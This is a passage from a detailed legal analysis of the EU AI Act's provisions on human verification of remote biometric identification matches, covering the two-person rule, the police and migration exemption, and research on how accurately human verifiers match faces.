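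The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adopts the central idea of the weak reading. It treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This definition applies to companies, and parallel provisions apply it to police. Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The test does not require corroboration. An officer who truly compares the faces would probably be meaningfully involved, but clicking "confirm" on every alert would not be enough. The Act has no authority over the meaning of an EU law, but it shows that a legislature can state the weak reading plainly, which the EU's legislators did not do.

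### Five decisions

The table shows what the ban would require in each of five situations. Other laws also apply, such as national rules on when police have enough suspicion to arrest someone.

| Decision | Enough on the weak reading | Enough on the strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Police stop after a live alert | An officer compares the pictures and agrees with the match | Also a sign that does not come from the pictures, such as a witness's description of the man's bag |
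| Arrest | An officer compares the pictures and is free to reject the match | Also an identity document, location records or a witness |
| Search warrant based on recorded footage | A detective or judge examines the images | Also evidence that links the suspect to the crime or the scene |
| Refusal of entry at a border | The ban normally does not apply | The ban normally does not apply |
| Exclusion from a shop | The ban does not apply | The ban does not apply |

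A **police stop** is the hardest to classify. If an officer asks a man for his name and he may walk away, his legal position has not changed. If the law obliges him to stay or show his papers, he has lost some of his liberty, and the effect is probably both legal and adverse. The strong reading is then hard to apply, because police often stop someone to find out whether the alert is right. A court that favoured that reading might hold that a brief identity check has no adverse legal effect, or it might accept what the officer observes on meeting the man, such as his height, his voice or a missing tattoo, which may show within seconds whether the alert is right.

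An arrest plainly has an adverse legal effect, and the Commission uses it as an example. The evidence police should add to a match depends on why they want the person. If there is a valid warrant, they need only confirm his identity, so a passport in the wanted man's name should suffice even on the strong reading. If they suspect him of a crime because of the footage, his passport proves only who he is, and they also need evidence that he is the man in the footage. The Commission considers that the prohibitions in Article 5 have direct effect, so people can rely on them in national courts. Someone police arrest solely because of a live match could try this. Nobody can rely on the AI Act's ban for matches from recorded footage until December 2027.

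A **search warrant** has an adverse legal effect because the occupants must let police into their home. It is less clear who takes the decision. Detectives who apply for a warrant have not yet changed anyone's rights, and the judge who grants it may not be a "law enforcement authority" under Article 26(10). If the judge is not, neither of them infringes the ban, even if the application contains nothing but a match. The CJEU refused to accept a very similar gap in *SCHUFA*, where each side could say that the other had taken the decision. If judges in practice approved nearly every application of this kind, the same reasoning would support treating the application as the decision. The risk is smaller if detectives tell the judge how they obtained the match and attach the images, because a judge who reads only that "the suspect has been identified" cannot check the identification. Where national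 law lets police or prosecutors order an urgent search themselves, Article 26(10) applies without this complication.

**Refusing someone entry at a border** also clearly has an adverse legal effect, but the ban will rarely apply. Article 5(3) concerns publicly accessible spaces, and the European Commission excludes border control areas from these, though not an airport's common areas. A scanner that a traveller steps up to is also not a remote system, because the traveller is actively involved. Article 26(10) could apply if border guards searched recorded footage to prevent a crime, but not if they were only enforcing immigration rules. Where the ban does not apply, the traveller has to rely on older law. Article 22 of the GDPR requires meaningful human involvement unless a law with safeguards authorises automated refusals. The Schengen Borders Code requires a reasoned decision from an authority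 with the power to take it. A guard should therefore examine the passport and the grounds for refusal, not just the match.

**Exclusion from a shop** may have a legal effect if the owner formally bans a customer, because in some countries the customer then breaks the law by coming back. It is less clear that being turned away once at the door has a legal effect. The AI Act's ban does not apply in either case, since the shop is not enforcing the law. Article 22 of the GDPR may apply in both, because it also covers decisions that affect someone in a similarly significant way, and losing access to the only supermarket in a village could qualify. If a guard had the authority to let the customer stay, the decision would fall outside Article 22, but that alone would not make it lawful, because the shop also needs permission to process biometric data. The European Commission cites a Dutch supermarket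 that was not allowed to use live face recognition against shoplifters because it had neither its customers' explicit consent nor a legal basis in a substantial public interest. If a shop runs a live search for shoplifters on behalf of the police, Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits it altogether, even if people check the matches.

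## What does the two-person rule require?

From 2 December 2027, companies that identify people in camera footage will have to follow the two-person rule, and so will police unless the law exempts them. In the European Commission's published text, Article 14(5) requires oversight measures that ensure "no action or decision is taken by the deployer" based on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

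The legislators placed this requirement on the companies that build the systems, but it concerns what users do, so it is awkward to enforce. They also did not specify how separate the two checks must be.

### Which systems need two verifiers

The rule covers remote biometric identification, live or recorded, which is point 1(a) of the Act's list of high-risk uses. Besides facial recognition, the European Commission counts software that compares recorded voices with known voiceprints and tools that compare tattoos in child abuse images with a database of suspects.

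The two-person rule has a broader scope than Griesel and Matschak (2025) suggest. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* calls the scope "conceivably small" because live systems are lawful only in narrow circumstances and the Council wanted an exemption for border control. But the Act's restrictions on live systems apply only to law enforcement, its conditions for recorded footage are looser, and companies cannot use the exemption.

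A more important limit is that the rule covers only "remote" systems. The Commission does not regard a system as remote if people step in front of its camera to get in, so when a stadium checks arriving fans against a list of banned supporters, one steward could turn a fan away because of one alert. If the same club later searches footage from its wall cameras to find out who threw a flare, two people must confirm the result. The difference makes some sense because a wrongly identified fan may miss one match in the first case and the rest of the season in the second. However, the Commission bases the distinction on whether the fan stepped in front of the camera to get in, rather than on the consequences of a mistake.

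The Commission also leaves out "smart corridors", short passages where cameras film visitors from several angles so that people who have registered can enter a concert without stopping. Staff or automatic doors keep out everyone else. The Commission reasons that registered visitors take part actively. That reasoning doesn't apply to unregistered visitors, who never agreed to anything, but the system doesn't identify them, so two verifiers would have no identification to confirm.

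Some police tools fall outside the rule because they don't establish who someone is. Investigators may use software to group all appearances of the same face in crime scene footage, as long as they don't compare the faces with an outside database. The Commission treats this as a step before identification, but a mistake at this step can carry over into the identification itself. If the software confuses the attacker with a bystander who looks like him, police may run the clearest picture of the bystander against their files. Two verifiers could then correctly confirm the bystander's name without noticing that he was not the attacker.

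Providers can't avoid the rule by pointing out that a person already reviews the results. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. Article 6(3) does exempt some listed systems from the high-risk class, for example those that perform only a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

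The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, or to people who use a system for personal purposes. Someone who runs a stranger's photograph through a face search engine out of curiosity therefore does not have to follow the two-person rule, but a private detective running the same search for a client does.

### What has to wait for the second check

The two-person rule is much broader than the ban on acting on a match alone. It covers any action, even one that changes nobody's rights. Griesel and Matschak add the word "solely" when they paraphrase the rule, but it does not appear in the rule in either the 2021 proposal or the final text. Detectives who base an arrest on a match, a witness and a fingerprint are not acting solely on the match, but they still need two people to confirm the match.

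The check also has to come before any search for corroboration, because a detective who asks a phone company for a candidate's location records is already acting on the identification. Verifying a match can't count as acting on it, since otherwise nobody could pass a match to a verifier.

The rule is inconvenient with live cameras, because even following a man counts as acting on an alert and the legislators made no exception for urgency. Read literally, it means a shopping centre's guard must wait until the second verifier has finished before following him. But the legislators added in the recitals that the requirement should cause no unnecessary burden or delay, and a court might rely on this to tolerate harmless steps such as keeping the man in view.

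The rule seems excessive for some of the other uses it covers, such as the Commission's example of a broadcaster that searches its archive for public figures. Adding a minister's name to an old clip is an action based on an identification, so two archivists would have to confirm every label. The broadcaster could argue that Article 14(3) requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks", but the two-person check applies "in addition" to the ordinary oversight measures, which suggests it is a fixed minimum. The broadcaster may have a better chance of avoiding the rule through the Article 6(3) filter.

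When a system returns a ranked list of candidates and a detective picks one, it makes more sense to treat that pick as an identification resulting from the system than as the detective's own. The detective can then be one of the two verifiers. A provider might argue that the identification comes from the detective, because a list of ten names identifies nobody. But the rule would then not cover a large share of searches in recorded footage, which the Act plainly lists as high-risk.

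No one has to confirm a result of no match, so police can drop a line of inquiry because of one, even if the system missed the culprit. But if they release a suspect because the system identified someone else, they are acting on an identification, so two people must confirm it first. This applies even though the ban on acting on a match alone does not cover releases.

### How separate the checks must be

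The Commission's 2021 proposal already required two people to check a biometric identification. A Council of the European Union note dated 24 November 2023 sets out the later changes side by side.

| Text | "Separately" | Competence, training and authority | Exemption for police, migration, border and asylum authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No | No | No |
| Council position, December 2022 | Yes | No | Yes |
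| Parliament position, June 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| Draft agreement, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | In brackets, not yet agreed |
| Final Act, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The governments in the Council thus made the check stricter but also asked for an exception to it. Parliament added a requirement that verifiers be qualified. After November 2023, the drafters made a smaller change, replacing "unless this has been" with "unless that identification has been". The new wording makes clear that the verifiers confirm who the person is and do not have to approve the arrest or stadium ban that follows.

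The 2021 proposal already required two people, so the word "separately" in the final text must add a further requirement. Two officers who look at one screen together and agree might have satisfied the proposal, but they would probably not satisfy the final text. A supervisor who countersigns a colleague's report without looking at the pictures would probably not satisfy it either, because she has confirmed the identification without verifying it.

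It is less clear whether the second verifier may know what the first one concluded. The legislators did not write "independently", and Article 14 does not expressly require blind verification. A court could hold that two full examinations at different desks are separate even if the second verifier has read the first one's answer. It could also hold that seeing the answer beforehand means the second check is not separate. The purpose of the rule favours blind verification, since a second verifier adds little by repeating the first one's view, but the wording alone doesn't settle the question.

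*Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory text and reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that the two people may come from one or more organisations and that one of them may be the person operating the system. A shop with a single guard on duty could therefore use a colleague in a security company's control room as the second verifier. The recital does not exclude the provider's employees, who have an interest in the product looking accurate. A second computer program does not count, because the verifiers must be natural persons.

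The recital adds that "it could be sufficient" if the system automatically records the separate verifications in its log. This is more naturally read as sparing deployers a second set of paperwork than as letting two clicks replace the verifications, because a log can record a verification only if somebody has carried one out. In any case, a recital can help a court interpret an article but can't remove a requirement from it.

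### What providers and deployers must do

A provider can build the second check into the product, for instance by locking a match until two users have confirmed it from separate accounts. It can also leave the check to the deployer, in which case the instructions for use must describe it. Both options appear in Articles 13 and 14, as Osborne Clarke reprints them. A lock is more reliable because a guard in a hurry can ignore the instructions, but it cannot prevent one guard from using a colleague's password or show whether the second user looked at the pictures.

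Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, also lists a duty to suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

A deployer who skips the second check therefore usually breaks the Act, but by disregarding the instructions rather than by breaching Article 14(5) itself. The result depends on how it happened:

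- **The instructions require two verifiers and a store routinely uses one.** The store violates Article 26.
- **One guard acts alone on a busy Saturday.** This is less clear. If the store trained its guards, scheduled two for every shift and checked the logs, it may well have taken appropriate measures.
- **The instructions don't mention a second verifier.** The provider has sold a non-compliant system, but the deployer has followed its instructions. Recital 73 is worded like a direct prohibition on deployers, yet a recital can't create a duty that the articles lack, and a court would probably not uphold a fine on that basis.
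- **The deployer disables a lock.** This is probably a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines to include unplanned changes that affect compliance with the high-risk requirements. Under Article 25, the deployer then takes on the provider's duties.

A police force that develops its own software and puts it into service under its own name is a provider from the start, so Article 14(5) binds it directly.

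Article 99 sets fines for breaches of Article 16, which obliges providers to meet all the design requirements, and of Article 26, which covers deployers. It does not list Article 14 itself. The maximum fine for breaching either listed article is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A retail chain with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, and a small security firm with a turnover of €4 million could face up to €120,000. For prohibited practices under Article 5, the maximum rises to €35 million or 7%.

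Each Member State decides whether public authorities can be fined, and how much, so in some countries a police force might face no fine. National law, not the Act, also determines whether an arrest made without the second check was unlawful and whether a court may use the evidence.

### One alert from start to finish

In this example, a spectator throws a flare at a football match in 2028 and injures someone. The club compares footage from its wall cameras with photographs of its season-ticket holders. We assume that data protection law allows this, which is far from certain, and that the club's system is too new to qualify for the grace period. The software reports one match above its threshold.

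1. The system logs the start and end of the search, the database it used and the picture that led to the match. It keeps the match locked.
2. The operator compares the picture of the thrower with the photograph on file. She looks for differences as well as similarities, considers whether the footage is good enough for any conclusion, and records her answer.
3. A second trained employee receives the same two pictures without seeing the operator's answer. The club is being more careful here than the wording clearly requires.
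4. If both confirm the identification, the system logs who they are and releases the match. The club may now write to the man, ban him or give his name to the police.
5. If either of them rejects it or can't tell, the match stays locked.

The AI Act doesn't require the club to corroborate the match before banning him, but the club would be foolish not to check its own ticket data, which may show that he entered through a stand on the other side of the ground.

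If the club gives the name to the police, the police depend on the club's checks. Article 14(5) restricts the deployer, which here is the club. The police must follow their own rules on suspicion and evidence, but the AI Act doesn't require them to have two officers repeat the comparison.

The AI Act sets out no procedure for disagreement between the verifiers. If one says yes and the other says no, two people have not confirmed the identification, so the club may not act on it. But Article 14(5) requires confirmation by "at least two" people, so the club might ask a third. If the third person also says yes, two people have confirmed the match, which satisfies a literal reading of the rule.

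A tie-break of this kind lets more false matches through. If each verifier wrongly confirms a share *q* of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, two verifiers who must agree will confirm a share *q*². With a third person to settle disagreements, the share rises to *q*²(3 − 2*q*). In the earlier crowd example, there were about 4.5 true and 10 false alerts, and a verifier confirmed 95% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Two verifiers who must agree would confirm about 4.1 true and 0.4 false alerts. With the tie-break, they would confirm nearly all 4.5 true alerts and about 1 false one. Real verifiers tend to find the same faces confusing, so more false alerts would probably get through with or without the tie-break.

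Asking colleagues until two say yes would be much worse. On the same assumptions, a club would have to ask ten people on average to find two who would confirm a false match. The provider's instructions should therefore fix in advance how many people the deployer may ask and what happens if they disagree. Discussion between the verifiers can help if one has noticed a scar that the other missed. But if one changes her mind because her colleague is senior, it is doubtful that both have confirmed the match separately. The safest course is to record both answers before any discussion and treat a disagreement as a no unless new information turns up.

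The log may not show any of this. Article 12(3)(d) requires that the system be able to record who took part in the verification. That should cover anyone who rejected the match, but the minimum list does not include the verifiers' answers, their reasons or the time they took. A supervisor who finds two names beside a match can't tell whether the verifiers studied the pictures for ten minutes or two seconds, or how often they disagree with the system. Providers should also record answers and times, which they could easily do.

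Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. A criminal trial may start later, so a club that deletes its logs after the minimum period could leave the accused without a record of who confirmed the match.

### Standards, guidelines and tests

Providers who want more detail are waiting for a European standard. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has requested and cited in its Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but Griesel and Matschak expect companies to follow them to avoid having to interpret the Act themselves.

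The European standards bodies first planned a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, but later split it. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft on logging, went out for comment in May 2026. Its part on remote biometric identification follows the Act's minimum list, with a clause on the people involved in the review. Germany's standards institute published the draft on human oversight on 7 August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. Neither draft creates a presumption of conformity, and both may still change.

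The oversight draft has a separate part on remote biometric identification. DIN's published contents list includes clauses on the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", on mechanisms for reviewers' independence, and on reviewers' competence. These headings suggest a stricter reading of the rule than the Act's text alone. A provider relying on the standard would probably have to build in some way to block unreviewed outputs, and the committee evidently thinks that separate checks involve some independence. Another clause covers testing for automation bias.

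The European Commission has given less help with the wording of Article 14(5). Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) deal with which systems are high-risk, and leave the requirements for those systems and the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The draft guidelines are not binding, and their examples may change, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency offers practical recommendations on human oversight in a guide last revised in December 2025, before the standard was split (AESIA, 2025).

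Even a finished standard leaves open how an inspector would find out whether the checks work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments on how effective oversight is in a particular setting. A checklist might include whether someone has told the overseers that people tend to trust AI too much. For the two-person rule, an inspector could similarly check whether the software requires two accounts and whether every match in the log has two names beside it. These checks take little effort and would expose a store that never uses a second verifier, but not one where the second verifier approves everything.

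To estimate how often a pair of verifiers lets a false match through, an inspector could plant false matches among the real ones and count how many the pair accepts. If the pair accepts 5% or more of false matches on average, the chance that it would stop 59 planted ones in a row is below 5%, since 0.95^59 is about 0.049. After 59 trials without a mistake, the inspector can therefore be reasonably confident that the rate is below 5%, at least for false matches as difficult as the planted ones. If the pair accepts one, the inspector needs 93 trials to support the same conclusion. A large police force could manage this in a few weeks. A club that gets one match a month would have to show its verifiers several years' worth of false matches, and they would soon learn that the right answer is nearly always no.

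## When may police and border authorities do without the second person?

Under the second subparagraph of Article 14(5) of the AI Act, police, border, migration and asylum authorities may act on an identification without a second verifier where "Union or national law considers" the two-person requirement disproportionate. That disproportionality must be established in law before the exemption applies. Private companies acting for themselves can't use the exemption. A football club could therefore need two people to verify a fan's identity before banning him, even in a country where police could arrest him after one person's check.

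The exemption depends on a system's purpose rather than its operator, so a security company searching footage on police instructions could also be exempt.

### How the exemption grew

The Commission's 2021 proposal required two people and made no exceptions. A Council document, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), collects the comments that governments sent that autumn. Spain wanted a single, suitably qualified verifier. It pointed out that authorities use biometrics often, especially at borders, and feared that double checks would tie up an unreasonable number of trained staff. France also proposed one person, calling two "excessive" for staffing and practical reasons. Both governments would have relaxed the rule for everyone, including companies.

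Portugal wanted a stricter rule. It suggested that the verifiers make separate assessments, for example with one of them in the field looking at the person from a different angle, rather than sitting side by side at the same screen. It also warned that human supervision must not be used to legitimise systems that should not be used at all.

The Council of the EU eventually kept the requirement for two verifiers but allowed some authorities to be exempted. Its *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), dated 23 September, allowed an exemption for border control only. Less than four weeks later, its *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022) extended the exemption to law enforcement, migration and asylum. The Czech government, which chaired the negotiations at the time, had redrafted the text after written comments and bilateral talks with other governments, but it gave no reason for the extension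 in its summary of the changes.

The October draft also changed which systems the rule covered. Earlier Council drafts had dropped the word "remote", which left it unclear whether the rule covered ordinary fingerprint identification. The new draft restored the word and specified that remote identification happens without people's active involvement. This took most routine border checks out of the rule, since travellers usually present a finger or face to a scanner. The same draft widened the exemption, although border authorities now had much less need for one.

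The Council text from the final negotiations in December 2023, which Henning published, lists the exemption under "Exceptions for law enforcement authorities" and marks it as a draft agreement. The exemption appears in the final Act almost exactly as the Council worded it in October 2022.

### Who decides, and whether silence is enough

The exemption requires a law, so a police chief presumably can't waive the second check by internal order. A national parliament can waive it, and so can the EU's legislators. An EU regulation on a shared database, for instance, could waive the check for every country that uses the database. It is less clear whether a minister's decree is enough, and this may depend on the powers that national law gives the minister.

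A law that never mentions the second verifier should not be enough to remove the requirement, because two verifiers are the default and such a law does not address whether requiring the second is disproportionate. A police statute which says that "an officer" must check every match is a harder case, because the government could argue that parliament had decided one person was sufficient. That argument would be fairly good if the parliamentary papers showed that lawmakers had weighed the burden of a second check, and poor if they passed the statute years before the AI Act existed.

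A country can put the waiver in a police act, a code of criminal procedure or an immigration law instead of the law that implements the AI Act, so someone who reads only its AI legislation could miss it. Many governments were slow to complete the separate task of appointing supervisors. A week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, not all member states had formally designated theirs, according to Pinto's *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). A waiver is less urgent, because the high-risk rules for biometrics and border control apply only from 2 December 2027 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

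A court could review the national exemption if, for example, police arrested a man after only one officer had confirmed a match, and he argued that the exemption was invalid. A state that relies on an exception in an EU law must still respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects liberty, private life and personal data. The national court could ask the CJEU how to interpret the exception.

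Proportionality, which usually limits what the state may do to people, here limits what the law may demand of the state, so a court would have to weigh the burden of a second check against the protection it gives. The word "considers" suggests that lawmakers have some discretion, and judges might intervene only if the assessment was clearly unreasonable. Even so, a waiver for all police searches would be much harder to defend than one for imminent threats to life or for small border posts at night. The government would also have to explain why a shared verification centre wouldn't solve the problem, since Recital 73 allows the two verifiers to work for different organisations.

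### One verifier or none

It is unclear what human checks remain once a law has used the exemption. Under the exemption, "the requirement for a separate verification by at least two natural persons" does not apply. On a narrow reading, this removes only the second person, and one competent person must still verify and confirm each identification before anyone acts on it. On a broad reading, none of Article 14(5) applies, and only the Act's general rules on human oversight remain.

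The narrow reading fits what Spain and France originally wanted, and courts tend to interpret exceptions to safeguards strictly. But a defender of the broad reading could point out that both governments proposed wording that expressly required one verifier, and the legislators didn't adopt it.

The general rules on human oversight may lead to a similar result. Solarczyk Krausová, in *The EU AI Act and Criminal Justice*, takes them to mean that when software reports a match, "a human must verify and confirm that result". Article 14(4) is less definite. It requires that the people overseeing a system be *able* to interpret its output and to disregard or override it, "as appropriate and proportionate", but it does not expressly require them to check every match. If that ability is enough, police could follow a man through a station because of an alert that nobody had checked, provided that an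 officer could override it.

National lawmakers could easily prevent this by requiring one trained person to confirm each identification. They should also require the system to log that person's name. The Act's minimum logging requirements cover the people involved in verification "as referred to in Article 14(5)", but an exempt authority might argue that it has no such people.

Providers also have to deal with these differences. A company that sells the same product in several countries may need a lock that requires two users in one country and can be switched off in another. If the company plans for this option from the start, a police force that lawfully switches off the lock is not modifying the system.

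### Staffing, queues and urgency

France and Spain objected mainly to the staff the two-person rule would require. Governments have continued to press for practical rules since the Act passed. In December 2025, national police delegations told the Commission that its guidelines on classifying high-risk systems must meet operational needs, according to a Council of the EU document. Those guidelines affect the two-person rule because it covers only high-risk systems.

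The extra work depends on the number of matches, not the number of people scanned. In the earlier example of 100,000 passers-by, a first officer confirmed about 6.3 alerts. A second verifier who spent two minutes on each would need about 13 minutes in total.

Keeping a second person available costs more than the checks they carry out. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even before holidays and sick leave. This could be a serious burden for a remote border crossing with three officers on duty, but much less of one for a national control room where dozens of people already work.

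Queues are a weaker argument for the exemption than they seem, because the two-person rule doesn't cover e-gates. The exemption could matter if cameras identified people as they walked through a terminal, but even then only those the system flagged would have to wait.

Urgency is a better argument, although neither France nor Spain raised it in their comments on this paragraph. If a live camera picks out a man whom police believe to be on his way to commit an attack, a delay of a few minutes could lead to deaths, while a mistaken stop would usually be over quickly. The parent of an abducted child would probably not want officers to wait for a second opinion before approaching the suspect's car. These cases support a waiver for emergencies, but not for a detective who is searching last week's footage for a burglar and can easily wait for a colleague.

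Spain also argued that police decisions are always subject to judicial control. This control is a safeguard, but it usually comes late. A judge may not see the case until the suspect has spent a night in a cell, and can examine the identification only if the file shows how police made it.

### Where mistakes cost most

The exemption covers the authorities that can do the most harm with a wrong identification. A shop can turn away someone it misidentifies, but police can lock them up, and a migration authority's mistake may affect whether they can stay in the country. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, criticised the Council for exempting police and migration authorities from requirements for high-risk systems, and warned that police use of facial recognition could wrongly deprive people of their liberty. In a letter sent shortly before the final negotiations, Amnesty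 International (2023) wrote that AI in law enforcement worsens an already profound imbalance of power between the authorities and individuals. It urged governments to avoid "arbitrary exemptions" for migration control and law enforcement.

In the *Annex* to the statement "EU policymakers – regulate police technology!", civil society organisations specifically asked negotiators to reject the exemption from the second verifier in Article 14(5). They wanted strong human oversight to apply consistently, especially to police and migration authorities. They also opposed a blanket exemption for AI in the EU's migration databases.

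Outsiders may find it hard to learn how an exempt authority works, because the Act also frees police and migration authorities from registering their high-risk systems in the public database. A coalition statement published by EDRi objects that this will prevent affected people and journalists from finding out where the systems are used. A person who doesn't know that a system identified them can't ask how many people checked the result.

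The critics are right that the seriousness of the possible harm favours a second check. But some exemptions may still be justified, because a missed match can also do serious harm in police work. The better objection is that the clause is too broad. It doesn't limit the exemption to emergencies, require authorities to replace the second verifier with another safeguard, or make lawmakers publish the evidence behind their assessment.

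### Checks in other EU laws

Several EU laws on police and migration databases already require a human check, but they don't expressly require two people or blind verification:

- **Schengen Information System.** Police can enter fingerprints that an unknown suspect left at the scene of a serious crime. If someone's prints later match them, the 2018 regulation on police use of the system requires "expert verification".
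- **Eurodac.** This database holds biometric data of asylum seekers and irregular migrants. Under the 2024 regulation, a trained expert must check a hit that is based on a facial image alone.
- **Prüm II.** This 2024 regulation lets police forces search each other's databases. After a search with a facial image, the country that made the request receives a list of candidates and must review it to see whether there is a confirmed match.

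These laws would give a government only weak support for arguing that the EU considers one expert sufficient. All three predate the AI Act, and a law can require one expert without implying that a second would be disproportionate. The question also arises only for remote searches, such as those using crime scene fingerprints or camera images.

The AI Act may not apply to INTERPOL, whose trained staff manually examine the candidates that its face recognition system finds. Article 2(4), as reprinted by Osborne Clarke, excludes international organisations that use AI for law enforcement cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided that they adequately protect fundamental rights. If INTERPOL runs the search, a national police force that receives the name is not the system's deployer and has to rely on INTERPOL's checks or carry out its own.

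### What still binds an exempt authority

A police force that is exempt from the two-person rule still has more duties than an exempt asylum office, because the AI Act's ban on acting on a match alone applies only to law enforcement.

| Safeguard | Exempt police force | Exempt migration or asylum authority |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight by people with competence, training, authority and support (Article 26(2)) | Yes | Yes |
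| Ban on adverse legal decisions based solely on the output | Yes | No, unless it is enforcing criminal law |
| Data protection limits on automated decisions | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | GDPR, Article 22 |
| Assessment of the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Yes | Yes |
| Annual reports on searches of recorded footage (Article 26(10)) | Yes | Yes |

The exemption makes the courts' interpretation of "solely" more important. If an officer can satisfy the ban just by looking at the pictures, one person's judgment may be the only safeguard against an arrest based on a false match. If police also need corroborating evidence, a suspect in a country that uses the exemption could be better protected than one whose match two people had confirmed from the same two photographs. For asylum offices, the protection depends largely on whether the overseer really examines the match.

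The impact assessment could show how an authority intends to manage without a second verifier, because it must describe the human oversight measures. The authority must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The annual reports, which must cover the use of systems for recorded footage, go to the same body and to the data protection authority. The Act does not specifically require these reports to include the number of matches the verifiers rejected, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether one person is enough.

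Member states may also pass stricter laws on using biometric identification systems on recorded footage. A parliament that exempts its police from the two-person rule could therefore require corroboration before any arrest, or limit the exemption to emergencies and have a second person review the match afterwards.

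## What competence, training and authority must verifiers have?

Whether one person or two check a match, the result depends on how well they can compare faces and whether they are free to reject the match. The AI Act requires verifiers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", but it sets no test score, qualification or minimum length of training. Experiments suggest this is a serious gap, because many people who compare faces in their jobs do it no better than students.

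### What the law asks for

The quoted words come from Article 14(5). Article 26(2), as Osborne Clarke reprints it, repeats them when setting out deployers' duties and adds "the necessary support", which the Act does not define.

Under Article 14(4), the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations (point (a)), for instance that it does worse with dim or angled pictures. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly (point (c)), so a verifier should not read a similarity score as a probability. Finally, they must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation (point (d)).

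Much of this knowledge has to come from the provider. The provider's instructions must state how accurate the system is, what is known to reduce its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people.

None of these provisions mentions the ability to compare two faces, but verifiers need it. Recital 73, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties competence to what overseers need "to carry out that role", and a verifier's role is to check an identification. Someone who understands thresholds but can't tell two similar men apart can't do this. A deployer might read Recital 91 too narrowly and conclude that anyone who understands the software is competent, because the recital, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, explains competence as "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy".

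The 2026 amendment weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Article 4 used to require deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of it. Deployers now only have to support its development, and need not guarantee a specific level for any individual. The amendment did not change the words "necessary competence" in Articles 14(5) and 26(2), so that requirement still applies to deployers of remote identification systems.

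A provider could fill the gap by requiring a minimum score on a face-matching test in its instructions, which deployers must follow. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, but only to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies. Providers have little commercial reason to be strict, though, because a customer who dislikes the test can buy from a competitor that doesn't require one.

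### How well people match unfamiliar faces

People are usually not good at comparing strangers' faces, though they may expect to be because most can recognise a friend in a bad photograph. Average accuracy on laboratory tests is often between 60% and 90%, where guessing would give 50% (Carragher and Hancock, 2026, *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*). In these tests, people have both pictures in front of them, the pictures are generally of high quality, and there is often no time limit.

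White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney passport office, who had done the job for more than eight years on average. Thirty officers had ten seconds to decide whether a student standing at their desk matched a photograph, which showed either the student or somebody similar. They wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and wrongly accepted 14% of the false ones. This was an easy version of the task, because the genuine photographs were only days old and the researchers had picked each false one from just 17 people of the same sex.

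If verifiers did equally well with the alerts from the crowd of 100,000 described earlier, they would confirm about 4.2 of the 4.5 true alerts and 1.4 of the 10 false ones. A quarter of the confirmed alerts would still be wrong. Real verifiers would probably do worse, because false alerts pick out lookalikes.

In a second test, 27 officers compared pairs of photographs on a screen. Overall they were not significantly more accurate than 38 students, although they took much longer. Thirty officers also took a standard test, the Glasgow Face Matching Test, and scored 79%, against 81% for the general population. Officers with more years in the job did no better in any of the three tests. White and colleagues suspect this is because officers rarely find out whether they were right.

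Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, list notaries and supermarket cashiers among the other groups who match faces no better than untrained people. As an exception, they mention a study in which German passport officers outperformed novices, though officers who had served longer did worse.

Comparing one pair is easier than searching a candidate list. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used real Australian passport photographs and the kind of software passport staff use to detect fraud. Each participant saw an applicant's picture above eight candidates the software had selected from over a million records. They had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that nobody matched. The applicant was in half the lists.

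The researchers tested facial reviewers, who check many faces quickly as one part of another job, and facial examiners, specialists who compare faces slowly and in detail, sometimes for a court. The 24 reviewers were right in 48% of cases, as were the 48 untrained people, while the 7 examiners were right in 69%. Someone who answered "nobody matches" every time would have scored 50% without finding any fraud. Examiners said that nobody matched as often as the others did when the applicant was in the list, but they picked the wrong person much less often.

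Most of the verifiers the AI Act requires will have jobs like the reviewers', and many will work with images of lower quality than passport photographs.

### Examiners and super-recognisers

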